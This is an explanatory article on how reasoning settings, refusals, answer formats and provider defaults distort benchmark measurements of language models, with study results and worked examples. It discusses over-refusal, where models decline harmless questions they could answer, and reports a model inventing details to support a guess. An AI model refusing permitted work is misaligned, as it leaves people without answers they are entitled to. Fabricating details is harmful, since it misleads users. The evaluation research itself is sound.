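# How reasoning modes, refusals and answer formats distort measurements of what language models can do

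## What does a benchmark score measure besides the model's ability?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Developers of language models use benchmarks to report progress, governments use them to judge risks, and customers use them to choose between products. The score is usually the percentage of questions the model got right. It depends on the model and on how the evaluator asked the questions and graded the answers. The same model can score higher if it writes out its working first, and lower if it declines some questions or the grading program misreads its answers.

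The vocabulary for this problem comes from psychological testing. A capability is a construct, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) defines as a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, cannot be measured directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and separated each into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Construct validity is the degree to which the score is evidence about the phenomenon. Only 53.4% of the articles reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity.

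A confound is something other than the quantity of interest that also changes the score, so its effect can be mistaken for a difference in that quantity. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed require a structured output format such as JSON. Some models have trouble producing the format, so a low score on such a benchmark may have little to do with the subject tested, such as mathematics or medicine.

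### How a model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network, and its weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. Training adjusts the weights, which normally stay fixed once people start using the model. Facts that the model can supply without looking anything up must therefore come from the weights, and researchers call such facts parametric knowledge.

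The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In one forward pass, the network runs all the tokens so far through its layers and gives a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so a longer answer takes more passes.

A model normally has a fixed number of layers, which limits what it can compute in one pass. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, explain that a longer input gives the network more to process in parallel but no more sequential steps. To get more steps, the model has to write a token and read it back in. It does this in a chain of thought, working through the question in writing before it gives a final answer. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, compare the limit to that of a student who fails to solve a maths problem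 in her head but solves it at once with pen and paper. Many current models have a setting that turns this reasoning on or off, or a graded one called reasoning effort.

Pre-training on very large amounts of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and may well follow a question with more questions. Instruction tuning then trains the model on examples of requests and suitable responses, after which it tends to answer. Developers also use this later stage to teach the model to be polite, add warnings and refuse harmful requests. The training that makes a model easy to test with questions therefore also produces much of the behaviour that distorts the results.

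### How an answer becomes a score

Evaluators take several steps to turn a benchmark's questions into a score, and they carry out those steps differently. *why benchmarking is hard*, an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, describes the steps for GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. The evaluator first puts each question into a prompt template. Epoch AI compared the templates in four widely used software libraries and found that only two tell the model to think step by step. The evaluator also chooses a company to run the model and sampling settings, such as how randomly the model picks each token. One open model averaged between 74% and 80% across different prompts and settings, but with so few questions, Epoch AI could not distinguish this spread from chance.

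The next step is answer extraction, in which a program finds the final answer in the model's text. For multiple-choice questions, the program usually searches for a pattern such as "Answer: C". For short factual answers, a second language model often reads and grades the response. Exact matching is much more common than grading by a model. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 81.3% of the benchmarks used exact matching at least in part, while 17.1% used a language model as judge.

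Some wrong answers on a benchmark are caused by the server running the model. When Epoch AI compared companies that host the same open models, it counted server errors that persisted after several retries as wrong answers, and some hosts also returned empty or cut-off replies. A model on an overloaded server therefore scored lower than the same model elsewhere. Epoch AI counted the errors this way to reveal the hosts' faults and does not normally do so in the scores it publishes, but a reader who saw only the percentages could not tell how many wrong answers were due to the server.

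### Three quantities that one score can stand for

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, which is how that capacity shows on a particular occasion. A textbook treatment in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction to language models and warns that passing or failing a single test does not settle whether a model has a capacity. The distinction leaves open which capacity a benchmark score reflects, and on which occasion, and at least three answers are in common use.

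A benchmark score may be meant to measure what a model's weights store. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates a model's size from its answers to questions about obscure facts, and it needs facts that the model cannot work out from other facts. Reasoning can distort this kind of measurement because it may let the model infer or guess an answer it never stored. For this reason, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, switch reasoning off when they test whether a model has encoded a fact. They give the model a Wikipedia passage that stops just before the fact and check whether it can supply the rest.

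With reasoning switched off, however, models fail to recall some of the facts they have stored. By that passage test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, yet without reasoning they could not recall 25–33% of them when the questions came in other forms. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) likewise reports that reasoning helps models recall simple facts that are otherwise almost unreachable. *Inside-Out* (2025) found that a scoring method using three models' internal states detected on average 40% more knowledge, in relative terms, than the models expressed in words. A question-and-answer test with reasoning off is therefore likely to understate what is in the weights, while the same test with reasoning on may mix recall with inference.

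The score can also be used to measure what a model can do when it is allowed to reason. When Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, it takes each model's highest score across settings such as reasoning effort, because it wants to measure the upper end of the model's capabilities. Searching for prompts, settings and tools that bring out what a model can do is called elicitation. For this use, reasoning is part of what is being measured, but refusals are a confound, because a model that refuses to answer a chemistry question hasn't shown how much chemistry it knows.

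The score may also describe what a user gets by default. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which adds a chat interface, content processing and web access and may combine several models. Users get the system. If it refuses, they have no answer, so the refusal belongs in the measurement. Whether reasoning and web access belong there too depends on the product's default settings. Web access can change scores greatly. Models score almost perfectly on the factual questions of *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) once they have tools, and the paper recommends the benchmark only for measuring parametric knowledge.

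So evaluators cannot call reasoning effort or a refusal a confound until they have said which quantity they want to measure. Misread answers, however, distort all three quantities. For example, a scoring program may miss the answer in "That would be Canberra, I believe", though a person reading it would not. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction. It says that evaluators should always score outputs in a comparable way, but that the settings used to generate the outputs may differ with the purpose of the test. It is joint guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Such guidance is new. In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, still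 described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

### A simple decomposition

A short formula helps to keep the pieces apart:

score = share of questions attempted × share of attempts read correctly × accuracy on those

Refusals lower the first factor and faulty answer extraction lowers the second. Reasoning mainly affects the third, which is what most readers have in mind when they see a score. Suppose we score two invented models and count every refused or misread question as wrong.

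| | Questions it can answer | Attempted | Read correctly | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 80% | 95% | 60.8% |
| Model B | 70% | 98% | 99% | 67.9% |

Model B ranks first by seven points even though Model A can answer more of the questions, mostly because A refuses some of them. With a perfect grading program, A would still trail by 64% to 68.6%, but with the original grading it would draw level if it attempted a little over 89% of the questions. The ranking is wrong for someone who wants to know which model is more capable. But a user who reads the answers personally and cannot get around the refusals has good reason to prefer B, since they get 68.6 correct answers per hundred questions from B and 64 from A.

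The calculation assumes that the three factors are independent. If an evaluator measures accuracy only on the questions that a model attempted and the program read correctly, the multiplication is exact by definition. The example instead uses the share of all questions that the model can answer, which works only if refusals and misreadings are equally likely on easy and hard questions. If the 20 questions in a hundred that A declines are exactly the 20 it could not have answered, it gets everything it attempts right and scores 0.80 × 0.95 × 1 = 76%, well ahead of B. If it could have answered all 20, its accuracy on the rest falls to 75% and its score to 57%. With the same refusal rate, the score could also fall anywhere between these two figures.

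This is a good reason to publish the factors as well as their product. *SimpleQA Verified* partly does this by reporting each model's overall accuracy, the share of questions the model attempted, and its accuracy on those.

### Two ways of declining, and two kinds of filler

Which end of that range is more realistic depends a good deal on why the model declines. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, distinguish two cases that look alike. In a safety refusal, the model turns down a request as harmful or disallowed, even though it may be able to comply. In an abstention, it lacks a sufficient basis for a reliable answer, perhaps because it lacks the relevant fact or the question rests on a false premise.

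A model that abstains with good judgement mostly skips questions it would have got wrong, so it loses few points. Safety refusals depend on the subject of the question, so the model can refuse questions it would have answered correctly. Some of these are over-refusals, which are refusals of questions that are harmless or that the model could have answered. A biology benchmark is an obvious place to expect them.

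Studies define "abstention" and "refusal" differently. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) uses "abstention" for every way of declining, including refusals on grounds of harm. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) uses "refusal" only when a system declines a request on safety or ethical grounds. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) uses "refusal" more broadly and separates cases where the model cannot answer from cases where it should not. A "refusal rate" from one study may therefore include answers of "I don't know" that another study leaves out. A model may also say that it cannot answer and then offer a guess. *Know Your Limits* classes this as partial abstention, and an evaluator has to decide whether to count it as an attempt.

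"Filler" also has two unrelated meanings. Conversational filler is the greeting, the caveat and the restated question that a chat model puts around its answer. It can cause grading errors, because a program that looks for a single letter on the last line may find an offer of further help there instead. Filler tokens are symbols that researchers insert between the question and the place for the answer. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) use rows of dots or a plain count (1 2 3 4 5). The symbols contain no information about the problem, but they give the network extra positions at which to compute, and some models then get more answers right. In the formula, conversational filler mainly risks lowering the share of attempts read correctly, while filler tokens can raise accuracy itself.

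## How does reasoning before the answer raise a score?

In the formula above, reasoning mainly raises accuracy on the questions a model attempts, because a chain of thought gives it more steps than one forward pass allows. Maths scores can rise by 60 points or more, while scores on some multiple-choice tests barely change. Scores on simple factual questions also rise, which is harder to explain because these questions seem to need no working out.

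### What a written token adds

During one forward pass of a transformer, the usual design for a language model, information moves only upward through the layers. Each layer uses the results of the layer below it, at the current token and at earlier ones. A step that depends on another step's result must therefore happen in a higher layer, and after the top layer the model must produce a token even if the calculation is unfinished. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) explain in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that the chain of thought is the only route from later layers back to earlier ones, because its tokens are fed back in at the bottom.

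They also calculated an upper limit on the steps in one pass, counting basic operations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. For the largest model in Google's open Gemma 3 family, the longest sequence of operations that depend on one another is at most

11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens in the text. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps to more than 11,000.

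He and colleagues measured how many steps a network can carry out in a single pass. They trained small networks to read a list of moves in a puzzle with 60 possible positions and name the final position. Without a chain of thought, networks with two layers could follow about 8 moves, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight about 110. Four-layer networks that wrote down the position after every move solved lists of up to 128 moves without error. When He and colleagues replaced the written positions with filler, accuracy fell to chance, one in 60. A much larger open model, Qwen3-32B, solved 62% of four-move puzzles with its chain of thought and at most 3% without. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) explains that when each step of a problem depends on the last, a fixed number of passes cannot solve the problem at every length, but a number that grows with the problem can.

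The chain also serves as working memory. He et al. edited finished chains that four open reasoning models had written for maths problems, then made the models answer immediately. Replacing the chain with filler lowered accuracy by 52 to 82 points, depending on the model and the benchmark. Shuffling its sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, but shuffling its tokens lowered it as much as deleting the chain. By the end of the chain, the model only has to find the sentence that states the answer, so the order of the sentences hardly matters.

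Reasoning first helps for a similar reason on questions that link several facts, such as where the author of a certain book was born. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves that answering such a question directly takes more capacity than recalling a single fact. If the model first writes down the intermediate fact, here the author's name, it needs only the capacity to recall a single fact.

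### Which tasks gain

The standard reference, *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2025), first appeared in 2024, before most models had a built-in reasoning mode. It collects 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers that tested models both with a chain of thought and with direct answers. The chain of thought added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on maths and 6.9 on logic. Across all other categories, the average rose only from 56.1 to 56.8. The researchers' own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern, with gains as high as 66.9 points on the word problems of GSM8K. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, as much as 95% of the gain came from cases where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

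Sprague and colleagues then tested which part of solving a maths problem benefits from chain of thought. They had models write a plan for each problem as a short Python program. When models answered directly from the plan, they improved little. They improved much more when they worked through the plan step by step, and running the program on a computer usually did better still. The chain of thought mostly helped models carry out calculations and keep track of the results.

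Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, found the same divide in three open models. A chain of thought added 54 to 68 points on two maths benchmarks and at most 4.6 on MMLU and ARC, a set of science questions. Kurtulush also sorted the GSM8K problems by the number of calculation steps they need. These are the results for the largest of the three models, Qwen-2.5-32B:

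| Steps in the problem | 1 | 2–3 | 4–6 | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a chain of thought | 54.2% | 53.8% | 18.0% | 7.1% |
| With a chain of thought | 97.9% | 94.8% | 91.5% | 92.9% |

The last column covers only 14 problems, but the trend fits the explanation that a model can do only a limited number of steps per pass. Memorised answers do not explain the trend, because the gap stayed at 60 to 65 points when Kurtulush used versions of the problems with different names and numbers. The lack of improvement on MMLU and ARC is weaker evidence. The models already got 69–95% of those questions right without a chain of thought, which left less room to improve, and they may have seen the questions in training.

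A low maths score with reasoning off can therefore mislead. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, tested separately whether a model can set a problem up and whether it can compute the answer. One of their problems says that Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. In the ordinary version the model must answer 10. In a second version it only has to give the expression, 12 × (50/60), and in a third it does so with letters in place of the numbers. A fourth version gives the expression and asks for its value. Averaged over four models, a chain of thought raised accuracy by these amounts:

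| What the model has to do | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Solve the whole problem | 62.8 |
| Compute a given expression | 58.7 |
| Set up the expression with numbers | 17.6 |
| Set up the expression with letters | 6.7 |

The comparison slightly favours setting up a problem over calculating the answer, because a model gets several passes to write an expression but only one or two to write a short number. But Cheng and colleagues also examined Llama-3 8B's internal states as it answered simple problems in one pass. The choice between adding and subtracting appeared around layers 13 and 14, and the computation began around layer 18. When they copied the internal state for "subtract" into an addition problem, the model's answer changed from 8 to 2. So the model worked out what to calculate without writing anything down. With reasoning off, a word-problem score for models like these therefore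 largely measures how well they do arithmetic without written steps.

Telling a model to reason also helps less than it used to. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked eight models each GPQA-Diamond question 25 times per prompt. Compared with telling the model to answer directly, "Think step by step" added 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. It added only about 3 points for o3-mini and o4-mini, and lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 3.3. These last three models have reasoning built in, so their results show how little the prompt adds, not how much reasoning itself helps. Even when the prompt raised the average score, it could make answers less reliable. Several of the older models got fewer questions right in all 25 trials because they began to make occasional mistakes on easy ones.

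In small models that write code, reasoning can lower the score. In *Think Less, Code Better*, Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues (2026) added a comment telling the model to think step by step before it wrote a program. On the HumanEval programming test, the score of the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters fell from 64.6% to 49.4%, while the base version's score rose from 9.8% to 23.2%. About a third of the instruction-tuned model's loss came from answers that reached the length limit, but the programs that fit within it were also worse. The loss nearly disappeared at 7 billion parameters, and at 14 billion there was a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

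Model size alone doesn't determine the effect, though. Kurtulush recorded a loss of 28.7 points on the same test for a general-purpose Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, even though the limit was four times as high, and did not explain the loss.

Results from larger and newer models are mixed too. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested models on tasks about the individual characters in a text. Given one worked example, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.899 with reasoning off and 0.819 with it on, while Gemma4-31B did about equally well either way. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from the same series on questions about what other people believe. The reasoning models scored higher on one benchmark but lower in every pairing on another.

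Reasoning can also raise scores well outside textbook maths. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) tested how well models forecast the results of research ideas, measured by R², the share of the variation in results that the forecasts explain. R² rose from 0.35 at the lowest reasoning level to 0.49 at the highest for Claude Opus 5.5, and from 0.28 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra, but hardly changed for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The 2024 finding that only maths and symbolic tasks gain much from reasoning is therefore out of date for at least some of the strongest models.

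### Facts that need no working out

Reasoning helps even with a question that involves a single fact, such as "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" The account of limited steps doesn't obviously explain why, because there is nothing to calculate and no intermediate fact to find. The clearest measurements come from Calderon and colleagues, whose passage test for encoded facts is described in the previous section. They asked four questions about each of 2,150 facts. Two were direct, asking for the item that comes second in the source text, and two were reversed, for example by giving the venue and asking for the band. A model counted as knowing a fact only if most of its graded answers to each of the four questions were right.

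They then compared recall with reasoning off and on, looking only at facts that the model had encoded. "Rare" and "popular" here mean facts from the least-read and most-read fifth of the Wikipedia pages:

| Encoded facts | Reasoning off | Gain | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, popular | 84.6% | 11.3 | 95.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, rare | 63.3% | 20.1 | 83.4% |
| GPT-5, direct questions | 82.9% | 12 | about 95% |
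| GPT-5, reversed questions | 74% | 19 | about 93% |

Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps most where direct recall is weakest. Measured in points, this is true, but the weaker categories also had more room to improve. With reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro recovered about 73% of the popular facts it had been missing but only about 55% of the rare ones. GPT-5 recovered nearly equal shares, roughly 70% for direct questions and 73% for reversed ones. So a test made up of rare facts will show a larger effect from reasoning, even though reasoning is no better at recovering any given missing fact.

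They considered three explanations. Reasoning might make the answers more varied, making a correct one more likely. It might let the model derive the fact from other facts, or help it recall a fact it has encoded. They rejected the first explanation for models trained to reason, because these models' repeated answers to the same question became more consistently correct with reasoning on. To choose between the other two, they looked at facts the model did not know with reasoning off. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts the model had encoded, but only 5–20% of those it had not.

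This favours recall but doesn't rule out derivation. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model that never learned a fact may well also lack the related facts needed to derive it. Their main argument against derivation is that single facts like these hardly need to be derived.

### Two ways that reasoning helps recall

*Thinking to Recall* examines what happens during the reasoning. It uses hybrid models, which can run with reasoning on or off using the same weights, so the stored facts are the same in both modes. The test used 1,000 questions each from SimpleQA Verified and EntityQuestions, which is built from simple templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?"

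The researchers sampled up to 100 answers to every question and calculated pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. If c of n sampled answers are correct, the usual estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose a model gets a question right twice in 100 tries. Its pass@1, which is ordinary accuracy, is 2%, but its pass@50 is about 75%. A high value of k therefore reveals answers that the model can produce but seldom does. Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both datasets, and often by more at high k. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified, it nearly doubled some of the values. Questions labelled as needing several steps did not gain noticeably more than simple ones, although there were too few of them for a firm comparison.

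The controlled experiments used one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first tested whether extra computation helps even when the text means nothing. The researchers replaced each chain of thought with the words "Let me think.", repeated until the text was as long as the original, and had the model answer again. Accuracy rose from 20.6% with reasoning off to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. To check whether the model was only benefiting from being in reasoning mode, perhaps because its training used that mode more, the researchers also ran a version with the phrase written once. It did consistently worse than the long version. Since the two differed only in length, the extra computation must have helped.

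On SimpleQA Verified, results improved with up to about 2,048 tokens of dummy text and then declined. Like filler tokens, dummy text adds positions but no sequential steps. The extra positions appear to help somewhat with recall, whereas filler did not help the models in the 60-position puzzle.

The second experiment tested whether the content matters as well. When a model reasons about a factual question, it often lists related facts. The researchers suspected that these prime the answer, much as thinking about a subject can bring back a forgotten name. They proceeded as follows:

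1. A language model extracted the facts from each chain of thought.
2. It removed any that merely repeated the question.
3. It removed any that stated the answer, whether the correct one or the one the model had given.
4. Gemini 2.5 Flash then answered the question again with reasoning off and the remaining facts in its prompt.
5. For comparison, it also answered with meaningless text of similar length in place of the facts.

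The facts helped far more than the meaningless text and recovered most of the gain in pass@k. When the researchers put the list where the chain of thought normally goes, results on EntityQuestions matched those of full reasoning. A stricter filter, which deleted every fact that mentioned the correct answer, reduced the benefit but didn't eliminate it, so leaked answers can't account for all of it.

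In one example, the model was asked to name the tenth king of Nepal and answered wrongly with reasoning off. With reasoning on, its chain of thought listed the kings in order. When the first nine were included in its prompt, it named the tenth correctly. *Thinking to Recall* presents this as a classic case of priming, but the model can also continue an ordered list, so the example involves a little derivation too. In other cases, the text before the answer contains no useful facts. The model gave the wrong year for Mary Engle Pennington's entry into the National Inventors Hall of Fame, then the right one after a chain of thought that only restated the question and planned a search. It also gave the right year after a long run of dummy text, but not after a short one.

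*Thinking to Recall* attributes most of the gain to the recalled facts, based on pass@k over many tries, but most benchmarks score a single answer. With full reasoning, the model's single-answer accuracy was 27.9% on SimpleQA Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions, on slightly reduced sets of questions. With dummy text, it was 26.2% and 55.4%. Most of the single-answer gain therefore seems not to need meaningful content, although some of it may come from reasoning mode itself.

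A model may also list false facts, and these errors carry over to the answer. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of the chains in which every checked fact was true led to a correct answer, compared with 32.2% of those with at least one false fact. Part of that gap arises because hard questions produce both false facts and wrong answers. When the researchers compared chains for the same question, those with false facts still did worse, but by much less.

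### Does reasoning inflate the score?

If a score is meant to measure how many facts a model has stored, reasoning makes it too high only when the extra correct answers come from derivation or lucky guesses, rather than from stored facts that the model could not recall without reasoning.

For some facts, derivation is impossible. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, consider arbitrary facts, such as an individual's birthday, which nobody could work out from general patterns. Reasoning without search only processes what is already in the weights and the question. If A is the correct answer, M the trained model and R everything the model writes in response to the question, then

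I(A; R) ≤ I(A; M)

where I is the amount of information that one thing carries about another. However long the model reasons, its text can't contain more information about the birthday than its weights do. The argument limits the total and leaves open how much of it a model can get out without reasoning, which is where Calderon and colleagues found large losses.

Zhao and colleagues tested 14 reasoning models on three factual benchmarks and found that longer reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy. This doesn't contradict the gains described above, because they compared more reasoning with less, whereas Calderon and colleagues compared reasoning with none. Zhao and colleagues note that turning reasoning on can still help, but that the return on further reasoning levels off. The decline beyond 2,048 tokens of dummy text is consistent with that levelling off.

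They did find that longer reasoning changes how often a model attempts an answer. Most of the models had instructions to say "I don't know" unless they were sure. When gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, reasoned for longer on SimpleQA, the share of questions it got wrong rose by 25 points. In 95% of the new errors, it had declined to answer at the lower reasoning setting. When reasoning, it often started from a tentative guess and then invented details to support it. Grok-3 mini instead abstained more often when it reasoned for longer. So reasoning can alter the first factor in the formula as well as the third. If a benchmark doesn't penalize wrong answers, an extra guess can gain a point but can't lose one, so the score can rise with no improvement in recall.

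Figures from Calderon and colleagues give a rough idea of how much derivation and guessing could add to a score. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had failed to encode only 2–5% of the facts, and reasoning recovered at most about a fifth of those, which adds no more than about one point on the whole benchmark. By comparison, frontier models could access 10–20% of all the facts only through reasoning. For these models and facts, then, reasoning did little to inflate the score, because nearly all of the gain came from facts the models had already stored.

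This estimate depends on the passage test, which can be wrong. A model may fail to complete the passage even though it has stored the fact, or it may complete the passage by working out the missing words from the context. The facts also come from Wikipedia, which leading models have learned thoroughly. Gemma 3 27B had not encoded 23% of the facts, and the smallest Gemma 3 model had not encoded 85%. Derivation and guessing could affect the result much more with a weak model, or with questions as obscure as those researchers use to estimate a model's size.

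The gain from reasoning differs between models, so evaluators can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. In *Thinking to Recall*, the relative gain was largest for Qwen3-32B, the weakest of the three models at recall, so turning reasoning on narrowed the relative gap between them. In the forecasts of machine learning experiments, the three strongest models gained the most, which widened their lead.

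## How do evaluators switch reasoning off, and how do they check that it is off?

To find out what a model can do without reasoning, evaluators can use a provider's setting, put an empty reasoning block in the prompt, tell the model to answer at once, limit the length of the output or fix the form of the answer. They often combine these methods. None of them guarantees that the model stops reasoning, so careful evaluators also check the answers for reasoning.

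### Five ways to switch reasoning off

The simplest way to switch reasoning off is to change a setting in the request, such as a reasoning effort of "none" or a reasoning budget of zero tokens. Providers often don't disclose how these settings work. Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* describes OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, which take the setting from a line such as "Reasoning effort: low" in the system prompt, the text placed before the user's message. The line affects the model only because of its training. A developer can, for example, penalize long chains of thought more heavily when the prompt specifies low effort. Raschka presumes that OpenAI's GPT-5 models work similarly.

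With open models, evaluators can switch reasoning off by editing the response text directly. Many reasoning models write their chain of thought between an opening and a closing marker before answering. When a user turns reasoning off in Qwen3, a hybrid model, the software starts the response with both markers and nothing between them, so the model continues as if its reasoning were over. This works because Qwen3's developers trained it on examples in which an answer follows an empty block. Raschka calls this a hard switch. With a soft switch, the user asks the model not to think by including a short flag in the message.

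Evaluators can try to switch reasoning off in models that have no off mode by filling the thinking block with a fake thought, "Okay, I think I have finished thinking", and closing it. But the template for this method in *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) still asks the model to reason step by step, so the model can put a short chain of thought in its answer. The method saves tokens, but the resulting score doesn't measure what the model can do without a chain of thought.

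Evaluators can tell a model to answer immediately without any special access to it, but the model can ignore the instruction. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without*, Subramani told models not to reason or work anything out and to "emit the final answer on your very first token".

A tight output limit leaves little room for a written chain of thought, but it doesn't switch reasoning off. Reasoning usually counts toward the limit, so a model that reasons anyway may run out of tokens before it answers. This can happen even with a generous limit. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort spent 30,000 to 61,000 tokens reasoning on a single request and used up its 64,000-token allowance before it finished answering. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test in which raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens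 improved 197 of 512 answers and harmed none. A low score under a tight limit may therefore mean only that the answers were cut off.

A safer version limits the reasoning and leaves room for the answer. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) found that models do not reliably keep to a token budget stated in the prompt, so the researchers inserted the closing marker themselves once the reasoning reached a set length, and the model went on to its answer. A budget of zero is equivalent to an empty reasoning block. In *ReasonLab*, Preet, Lin and Patel (2026) allowed a fixed 4,096 tokens for the answer on top of the reasoning budget.

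The last method is to constrain the form of the answer. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, 31 of the 37 tasks call for a single-token answer. An evaluator can also write the start of the response and let the model finish it. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) began responses with "The answer is" and an open box for the answer. On open-ended maths problems, four models averaged 83.8% with reasoning switched off in the settings, about 71.6% with a strict instruction to answer directly, and 32.8% with the answer already begun.

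Two methods meant to measure a model without reasoning gave results 39 points apart. Part of the gap arises because many answers still contained some working when the model was instructed not to reason. But starting the answer for the model also causes errors. Across all types of question, DeepSeek-V4-Flash left the first box empty, unclosed or unreadable in about a third of its responses, and Lei and colleagues counted these as wrong. Models also sometimes corrected themselves in a later box, but these corrections did not count. The comparison is also not fully controlled, because the runs that started the answer for the model used a different version of DeepSeek and, for two of the other models, a smaller sample of questions.

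### One setting, several meanings

Evaluators who test many models usually rely on software to translate one setting for every provider. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), accepts effort levels from "none" to "max". UK AISI's *Reasoning*, a page of its November 2026 documentation, shows that "none" has very different effects:

| Effect of "none" | Models |
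|---|---|
| Reasoning is off | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini Flash models |
| Lowest available setting | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| Reasoning stays on | Claude Fable 5.x, Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.5 to 4.7, Gemini Pro models |
| Provider returns an error | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol |

When Inspect is told to turn reasoning off for Gemini Pro models, it logs a warning that reasoning stays on. For Claude Fable 5.x and Opus 5.5, it leaves the instruction out of the request, and the model reasons at its usual effort. Inspect's documentation mentions no warning in this case, so an evaluator who has not read it could publish the result as a no-CoT score.

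The effect also depends on which company runs the model. When an evaluator sets reasoning effort to "none" for a DeepSeek model, Inspect turns reasoning off on DeepSeek's own service and passes the value to Fireworks, a hosting company that accepts it. Another host, Together, doesn't recognize "none" as an effort level, so Inspect omits it and the model reasons, as DeepSeek's models do by default. To turn reasoning off on Together, the evaluator has to use a separate option.

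An effort setting of "none" that works through Inspect can fail without it. LLM-Rosetta is a tool that converts requests from one provider's format to another's, and its *Provider Reasoning Behavior* documents tests of the providers' live services in May and June 2026. DeepSeek's service returned an error for "none" and required a separate command to disable thinking. To disable reasoning in OpenAI's models, LLM-Rosetta omits the reasoning setting from the request. According to UK AISI, however, GPT-5.5 and later models reason at their default effort when a request doesn't set one.

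Other effort levels aren't equivalent across providers either. Inspect sends "high" to Mistral's reasoning models for every level from "minimal" up, because they offer only "high" and "none". DeepSeek V4 Pro currently runs requests for low effort at high effort. In GPT-5.6, the setting is a maximum, and the model may not reason at all on prompts it treats as easy, even at higher levels. A score labelled "high effort" can therefore include answers given with no reasoning.

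An evaluator who doesn't change the reasoning setting gets each provider's default, which is "none" for Mistral Medium 3.5, "low" for Grok 4.3, "medium" for most OpenAI models, "high" for Claude Fable 5 and "max" for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. A leaderboard that runs every model at its default would compare models that don't reason with models that reason as much as they can.

### Why older scoring methods no longer work

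Evaluators could once avoid most of these problems on multiple-choice questions by running the model over the question a single time and comparing the probabilities it gave to A, B, C and D as the next token. The model wrote nothing, so it had no chance to reason or refuse, and the grading program had no text to misread. But the method works only if the provider returns the probabilities.

Some providers now restrict access to token probabilities. OpenAI's models from GPT-5.5 on reject requests for them when reasoning at the default effort. With most of these models, the evaluator can still get the probabilities by setting the effort to "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol reject such requests at every effort level. For those two, the evaluator has to let the model write an answer and read it, which brings back the risk of refusals and misread answers.

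The same models reject the temperature setting, which controls how randomly a model picks each token. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so repeated runs give nearly the same answers. Preet and colleagues relied on this consistency to score only one answer per question. Without the setting, an evaluator may need several answers per question to tell a real difference from chance.

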